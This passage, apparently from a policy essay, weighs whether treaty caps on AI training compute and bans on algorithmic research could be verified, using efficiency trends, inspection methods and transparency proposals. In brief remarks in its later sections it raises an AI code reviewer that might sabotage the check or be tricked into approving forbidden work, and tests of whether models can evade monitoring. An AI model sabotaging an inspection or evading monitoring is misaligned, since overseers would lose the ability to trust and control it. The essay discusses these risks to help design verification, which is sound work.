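| MIRI, high end | 60 | 1, for about a day | 1.3 |

MIRI draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A LessWrong commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next models to match them looked like a huge advance.

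The objection is fair, but a catch-up rate may still be right for a low cap. MIRI's draft treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, and many existing models took more than that, so a cheater would be repeating what other developers had already done. A cheater trying to get past today's frontier would have no such example to follow, so the lower estimates seem a better guide in that case.

Epoch AI's much-quoted figure of 13 measures how fast the cost of using a finished model is falling. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. In one steep example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a score of 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than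 18 months later, a few hundredths of a cent. The figure of 13 doesn't belong in the formula for a training cap, because it measures the cost of use rather than training and depends on chip prices and profit margins as well as algorithms.

Even the price depends on how one measures it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted posted prices fell by about half in a year, while the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models generate more text per task.

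### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which suggests that recent gains in algorithmic efficiency have been large. That total includes training after pre-training, as backslashN noted. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

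The Claude models that stayed under 10^26 each used at most 2.6 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 did in 2024, yet the best of them are far more capable. The extra compute can't explain much of that difference. But Anthropic didn't give totals for individual models, so outsiders can't calculate g from the disclosure.

Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and he thinks methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three. If he is right on both counts, training a model as good as Fable 5.0 would now take about 10^26 FLOP, which ten thousand hidden H100s could supply in under a year. He argues that how much this weakens verification depends on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities need, which nobody knows.

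Progress may also be speeding up. One measure of it is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before its later training. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement on capability tests has not sped up to match, and Radar Digital reports that researchers disagree about why.

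### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula assumes that a better method helps a small run as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested this by removing the modern features of a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. Together, these features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding other improvements from the literature brought the total to less than a factor of 100. Researchers had previously estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

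They found most of the missing gain by comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Most of it came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and both changes help more as runs get bigger.

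This could help verifiers because each new method would cut a run by a smaller factor if earlier methods had already made it smaller. Suppose improvements cut a run of 10^25 FLOP sixfold in the first year, fourfold in the second and threefold in the third. After three years, the run would need about 40 H100s, rather than the 13 it would need if every year brought a sixfold cut. These numbers are invented, but Gundlach and colleagues give reason to expect diminishing gains.

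Researchers on a covert project could also overlook the best ideas. A method that helps only in very large runs may look useless in a small experiment, so researchers with few chips would have no reason to pursue it. The MIT researchers conclude that restrictions on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The largest models in the study had about 29 million parameters, so it took a long extrapolation to reach the runs of 2023, which the study puts at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is about 770 times that. A developer training at such a cap would already get all the gains the study describes, so the effect would protect an agreement only against methods that need even larger runs. The study also leaves out innovations after 2023, including reasoning models.

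Past research may also be a poor guide to research under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the MIT result but suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If a treaty made large runs illegal, the same researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work in small ones.

### Copying a stronger model, and thinking for longer

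Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new run's compute doesn't include what was used to train the stronger model, so the run can stay under a cap that the stronger model exceeded. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate partly for this reason. A cap could therefore weaken faster than sixfold a year if a cheater has a stronger model to copy.

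A rule could at least count the compute used to generate the answers. If the stronger model uses 450 billion parameters for each fragment of text, generating a trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9 percent of a 10^25 FLOP cap. Counting the compute used to train the stronger model would be harder, particularly if a foreign company trained it.

But a cheater can only distill a model that already exists. If an agreement held every developer to the same level, a covert project that wanted to go beyond it would first have to train a stronger model itself or steal one that a company had kept private. A company might notice a customer requesting a suspicious number of answers, but it wouldn't see what a thief did with a stolen copy.

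Distillation may also make Anthropic's figures look worse for verifiers than they are. Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from a larger model, Mythos 5. If so, a covert project without access to Mythos 5 could not reproduce Opus 4.8 with the same amount of compute.

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. With reinforcement learning, they reward it for good answers, which can teach it to reason at length before it replies. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Kaplan's data show a similar effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, but scored 137 while o3 scored 149, although Anthropic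 did not test all the models in the same way.

A training cap can cover reinforcement learning if it counts every stage of training, but it can't cover the reasoning a finished model does. That reasoning still takes chips. An H100 running a model with 450 billion active parameters at a tenth of the chip's peak speed would need about fifteen minutes to produce 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning.

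### Lowering the cap on a schedule

The most direct way to respond to improving algorithms is to keep lowering the cap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP, and lets governments change both thresholds later.

Anthropic has recommended a reduction of this kind for domestic regulation. When it supported SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the lower threshold would probably affect his company more than most, because it believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. At a g of 6, a tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of progress.

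A schedule fixed in advance would probably be wrong. If governments assumed a g of 3 and the true figure was 6, the cap would be eight times too high after three years. If they assumed 6 and the true figure was 2.1, it would be about 23 times too low and would forbid a lot of harmless work. Governments would do better to review the cap every few months, using results from declared models.

Ho and colleagues examined whether test scores could give early warning that progress was speeding up. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But when progress had not sped up, it still raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. Governments could use such a warning to start an inquiry, but they would be unwise to change a treaty because of it.

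A lower cap does almost nothing to stop hidden runs, because it makes smaller runs illegal without making them easier to find. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. After three years of algorithms becoming six times more efficient each year (g = 6), it could reach the same capability in just over a week. Lowering the size limit on unregistered clusters as well would eventually extend the rules to university departments and small businesses.

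### Limiting chips instead of runs

A cap on total chips covers experiments and reasoning as well as training runs. By restricting experiments, it may also reduce g.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for how much:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labor and a tenth of the compute, progress would slow to about 35 percent of its former pace, so a g of 6 would become 1.9. METR attributes 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because the company also had more compute for experiments. If he is right, a limit on chips would slow progress more. But the formula is only one proposed model, and AI could make research labor much cheaper.

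A covert project could gain far more from copying the legal developers' methods than from developing its own. If it had as much labor as they do but one two-hundredth of their research compute, the ratio in Plan A, then by the same formula it would improve its own efficiency by only about 18 percent a year. After two years, 10,000 hidden H100s would do the work of 14,000. If the project could copy the legal developers' methods and those improved sixfold a year, the same chips would do the work of 360,000.

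A hidden stock of compute therefore grows much more dangerous if legal developers keep making progress and their methods get out. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which studies how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, notes that secrecy about algorithms could slow the small developers considerably, but that they still catch up in the long run if the field shares any progress at all. Plan A would give up the protection of secrecy, since it makes companies publish their research.

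### Testing capability directly

Governments could also limit what models can do, regardless of the chips and algorithms used to train them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they could better understand and monitor their models. A developer with a more efficient algorithm would reach such a limit sooner, so the limit would not weaken the way a compute cap does.

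A limit on pre-training alone would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, as the Sonnet models show. Kaplan warned that such a limit could also push developers to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which might create safety problems of its own. Anthropic proposes instead to test what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and to measure how much of the work of developing new systems is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the labs' internal processes.

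Developers could cheat on such tests. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of a developer training a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss is infinite. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but might miss subtler ones without reading the training code and data. Auditors could also give a model extra training to bring out abilities its developer had suppressed.

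*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests testing models at declared organizations for improvements that their declared work can't explain. This could expose a lab that was using forbidden methods. It would also help inspectors estimate how capable a model a hidden stock of chips could train, since they would know how much compute each declared model had taken. But they couldn't test the hidden model itself, and their estimate would be too low if the covert project had found a better method.

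Larsen and colleagues warn of another danger, which they call an overhang. If an agreement limits finished models but not research, companies will keep discovering better methods that they aren't allowed to use. A company or government that later broke the agreement could apply all those methods at once. A covert project that stole the methods could do the same without leaving the agreement, and no test of a declared model would reveal it. Larsen and colleagues still favor limits on pretraining loss because such limits would provide more time, but they would prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well.

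## Could a ban on AI research be verified?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms as well as compute, because better algorithms can make AI more capable even under a compute cap. The amount of evidence this research leaves depends partly on how many chips it needs.

### How many chips a new method takes

Barnett (2025) tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty. Starting with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers described their training in detail, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in those models or their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

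Some famous AI ideas needed very little compute. The experiments behind the Transformer ran on one machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in a little over a day.

People summarize the study in different ways. Some say that half of the innovations needed only a few chips, and others say two-thirds. Both are right, because they use different cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Innovations below it |
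|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP in total | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP in total | 24 of 36 |
| Hardware as fast as 8 H100s | 13 of 23 |
| Hardware as fast as 16 H100s | 15 of 23 |

The hardware rows cover only 23 innovations because Barnett has no hardware figure for the other 13. Those 13 include most of the compute-intensive ones. Nine of them took more than 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take 8 H100s nearly eight months. If all 13 used more than 8 H100s, the share of innovations that used 8 or fewer would be 36 percent rather than about half.

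Research also requires more compute than it used to. Of the eight innovations dated 2024, only one used less than 10^22 FLOP. Barnett estimates that the computing power of the hardware used for a typical innovation roughly doubles each year, which would bring it to about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

This trend helps a verifier less than it might seem to. A hundred H100s, which fit in a shipping container, can perform 10^23 FLOP in a month. Even 1,000 would draw only about 1.5 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Barnett also points out that the figures show how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and give up sooner on bad ideas. But the study leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, so a whole research program would need considerably more compute than the papers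 report.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries either. DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 innovations the study lists for V3.

Scher concedes that clusters of fewer than 8 H100e are "effectively undetectable", because no known method could reliably find them all. Inspectors would have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in what researchers say and write, and in what happens when someone tries a new method in a large training run.

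### What the ban would cover

Inspectors would first need to know which research was restricted. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored sites, and improvements in AI chips. It would allow research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. An international body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit, and could move the boundary later.

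Much ordinary work would fall near that boundary. One critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about training data that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but the standard tests don't show it, and the paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. An inspector could know everything the company did and still be unable to say whether it broke the rules, a problem that doesn't arise in counting chips.

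The United States might also have trouble enforcing the ban at home. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have done so after the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, in 1979 to stop it from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. A law against publishing better ways to train AI would probably face the same free speech challenge. If a court struck it down, the United States might breach the treaty before China did, although skeptics usually worry that China would cheat while America complied.

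### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 possible methods in four groups. Five of them, including all three in the last group, would do more to prevent or discourage research than to detect it.

| Aim | Methods | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | A state can pick loyal staff |
| Watch declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, advance review of research plans | Nothing outside those organizations |
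| Check declared chips | 5 | Looking for new methods in training runs, screening the work that AI models do | Hidden chips |
| Stop dangerous tools from spreading | 3 | Protecting models, algorithms and data from theft | States are good at stealing, and may have their own |

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. Researchers could report anonymously, collect a reward and claim asylum for themselves and their families. Including families matters in China, where researchers might otherwise fear for their relatives.

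The historical record for this method is mixed. A defector revealed the scale of the Soviet bioweapons program, but only after the program had run for more than fifteen years and employed tens of thousands of people. A covert AI project could be much smaller.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, and Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Interviews would then be much less useful for finding a covert state project, because the observer would work for the government hiding it. In January 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq reported that scientists would not speak to them without an Iraqi official present. Better lie detectors might help, and Plan A's forecast that governments will be confident by 2040 that no covert project exists depends partly on them. But current ones are a weak basis for that forecast, because scientists still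 have not established that polygraphs work for screening, even though the CIA requires them for all its staff.

Inspectors could work on site alongside the researchers at known organizations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the draft treaty, a company like OpenAI might stop developing models and build products from existing ones, while a few American and Chinese auditors inside the company made sure it did nothing else.

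But auditors would learn a lot that a company wants to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about the evidence they can't see. Beijing would have no reason to trust an American evaluator this way, so it would want its own auditors to see the evidence, and they could then take Anthropic's methods home. For a hawk who already thinks China uses safety talks to acquire technology, this would be a serious objection even if China never broke the treaty.

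An AI reviewer could reduce the leak by reading a company's code, experiment logs and documents, and telling human inspectors only whether it had found forbidden work. Companies already use AI to check code for bugs. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had shown the reviewer all its code, and that nobody had tricked the reviewer into approving forbidden work. Scher adds that the reviewer itself might try to sabotage the check.

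### A list of approved methods

Under the draft treaty, training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, which would start with all the major methods already known. Developers would report these runs and hand over the code, and inspectors would check, probably by computer, that it used only listed methods. Use of any other method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

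This would be most useful against a cheater with few hidden chips. The cheater could discover a method on those chips but would need a bigger cluster to test it properly or to train a powerful model with it. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods show their full value only at large scale. If nearly all large clusters were under inspection, the cheater would have to use the method where inspectors would see it or not use it at all.

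Barnett's figures suggest how much the list might catch. Only a third of the 36 innovations took more than 10^22 FLOP, but seven of the eight from 2024 did. The figures are totals for all the experiments in a paper, while the treaty's threshold applies to single runs, so researchers could still have stayed under the threshold for some of the seven by keeping each run small.

The list would not stop a covert project with enough chips of its own. A project with 10,000 hidden H100s can do its research and training in the same place. A cheater might also disguise a new method as an approved one, or improve the training data instead of the code. Scher says inspectors would have trouble recognizing better data, and that ways of proving what data a developer used need more research.

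### Do only a few people matter?

Advocates hope that few enough people can advance AI for inspectors to keep track of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and say that many people in the field think only hundreds are critical. A wider count could include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or the tens of millions who may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

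A member of the MIRI team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of their current rate, but calls this a gut estimate. Even if it is right, ten years would bring as much progress as three years and four months do now. If algorithms currently improve sixfold a year, that is a gain of nearly 400-fold. Keeping the top 500 away from frontier research would slow progress, but a treaty meant to last for decades would need to stop many more people.

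Academics produced seven of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, and the authors worked in seven countries. Two of the innovations, including SwiGLU, a component of Llama 3, came from single-author papers. Inspectors who watched only the leading companies would have missed a good part of this work. But many of these papers are several years old, and frontier research has since moved further into companies that publish less, so the critical group may now be easier to identify.

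Legal penalties would deter most of the others. Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. This seems plausible for professors and researchers at private companies, who have careers to lose. But the estimate is little use for predicting research in a covert state project, where the government that would prosecute the researchers also employs them.

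Such a project would still need experts, and people might notice their absence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Inspectors could likewise track where known AI researchers work. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments went further and helped pay for civilian jobs for weapons scientists to make them less tempted to sell their skills. China could get around such tracking by training a team of young people unknown to foreign inspectors, though they would probably be slower than experienced researchers.

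### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that people do the research, and that is becoming less true. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it may be inaccurate, but other evidence also suggests that AI is doing more of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration,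 which requires that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

People still matter for now. OpenAI's staff decide which ideas to pursue, and according to Globaia, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model. A covert project in 2026 would therefore need some human experts, though fewer than it would have needed a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as showing no bottleneck that would keep the trend from continuing. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

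Whistleblowing, interviews and a watch on 500 experts would all be much weaker against a covert project that used AI systems as researchers. An AI system has no family to bring out of the country, doesn't go to conferences and can't defect. Suppose the project had 100 H100s and used half of them to run a model the size of a recent Claude Opus. On the assumptions used earlier for hidden chips, those 50 could run about 110 copies, while the other 50 performed 10^23 FLOP of experiments every two months. The project might employ only a handful of people.

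If AI models do the research, inspectors can monitor it far more closely than they could decently monitor people, since nobody objects on privacy grounds if they read everything a model writes for its work. AI companies already screen customers' requests for attempts to make biological weapons, and could screen for banned AI research too. Scher thinks this would be fairly easy to add, but that proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered every chip would be much harder. The screening would have to cover nearly every chip to give much assurance, because running a model takes so few of them.

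Governments could also try to keep models from becoming good enough to do AI research. Scher's examples are a rule that code may make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data and a limit on its scores in tests of AI research. Such limits would have been more useful a few years ago. As recently as 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest this has changed, and a covert project could keep copies of any models its government already had when a treaty began.

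### Publishing the research instead

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes "total research transparency". The legal developers would do their research in special data centers with both governments' monitoring equipment inside. Almost everything they learned would become public immediately, including code, algorithms and experimental results. Anyone could buy time on the chips there. The finished models and some of the training data would stay inside the data centers.

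To stop anyone from smuggling out a model, the data centers would send out no more than about a megabyte per second, and the public would get a copy of everything sent. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could still leave in under twelve days if it used the whole connection, so detecting a theft would depend heavily on the public copies.

Openness would make cheating at declared sites harder, because a company would have to fool every interested expert in the world instead of a few busy auditors. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms that their competitors would see immediately. A covert project with one good idea might get ahead of companies that each kept their discoveries to themselves, but if they shared everything, it would have to beat their combined knowledge with a small fraction of their chips.

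But a covert project could use everyone else's discoveries while keeping its own secret. The AI Futures Project compares total transparency with two more secretive systems and makes rough guesses about how much algorithmic progress would leak from each. In the "filtered" system, researchers work inside a guarded site, and auditors from both countries decide which reports can leave. In the most secure system, researchers and auditors can't leave the site or communicate with anyone outside.

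The table applies those guesses to 10,000 hidden H100s. It assumes that a project becomes more efficient only through leaks, and that if half the progress leaks, the project gets half as many doublings in efficiency.

| System | Progress leaked | Equivalent H100s after two years, if legal algorithms improve sixfold a year | If they improve twofold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 110,000 | 25,000 |
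| Filtered | 47% | 54,000 | 19,000 |
| Most secure | 14% | 17,000 | 12,000 |

At the current pace of progress, transparency would make a small hidden stock of compute as capable as a substantial one within two years. Plan A also tries to slow work on algorithms, so that legal developers discover much less that could leak. Transparency therefore depends on the same kind of restriction that is hard to verify, although inspectors could at least see the work of the researchers being restricted.

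The United States would bear most of the other disadvantages, because its companies have the most valuable secrets. Anthropic would not let METR publish evidence that might help competitors, so it would be unlikely to welcome a rule that published all its methods. The United States would also give up part of its lead over China, and couldn't get it back if the agreement collapsed, because published methods can't be made secret again. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies unable to keep results private might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

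The project recommends transparency anyway, because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than covert projects and thinks outside experts would catch regulators' mistakes. A China hawk would probably consider covert projects the bigger danger and prefer the most secure system. Under that system, the United States would rely on a small group of auditors, some of them Chinese, who could tell it very little about what they saw.
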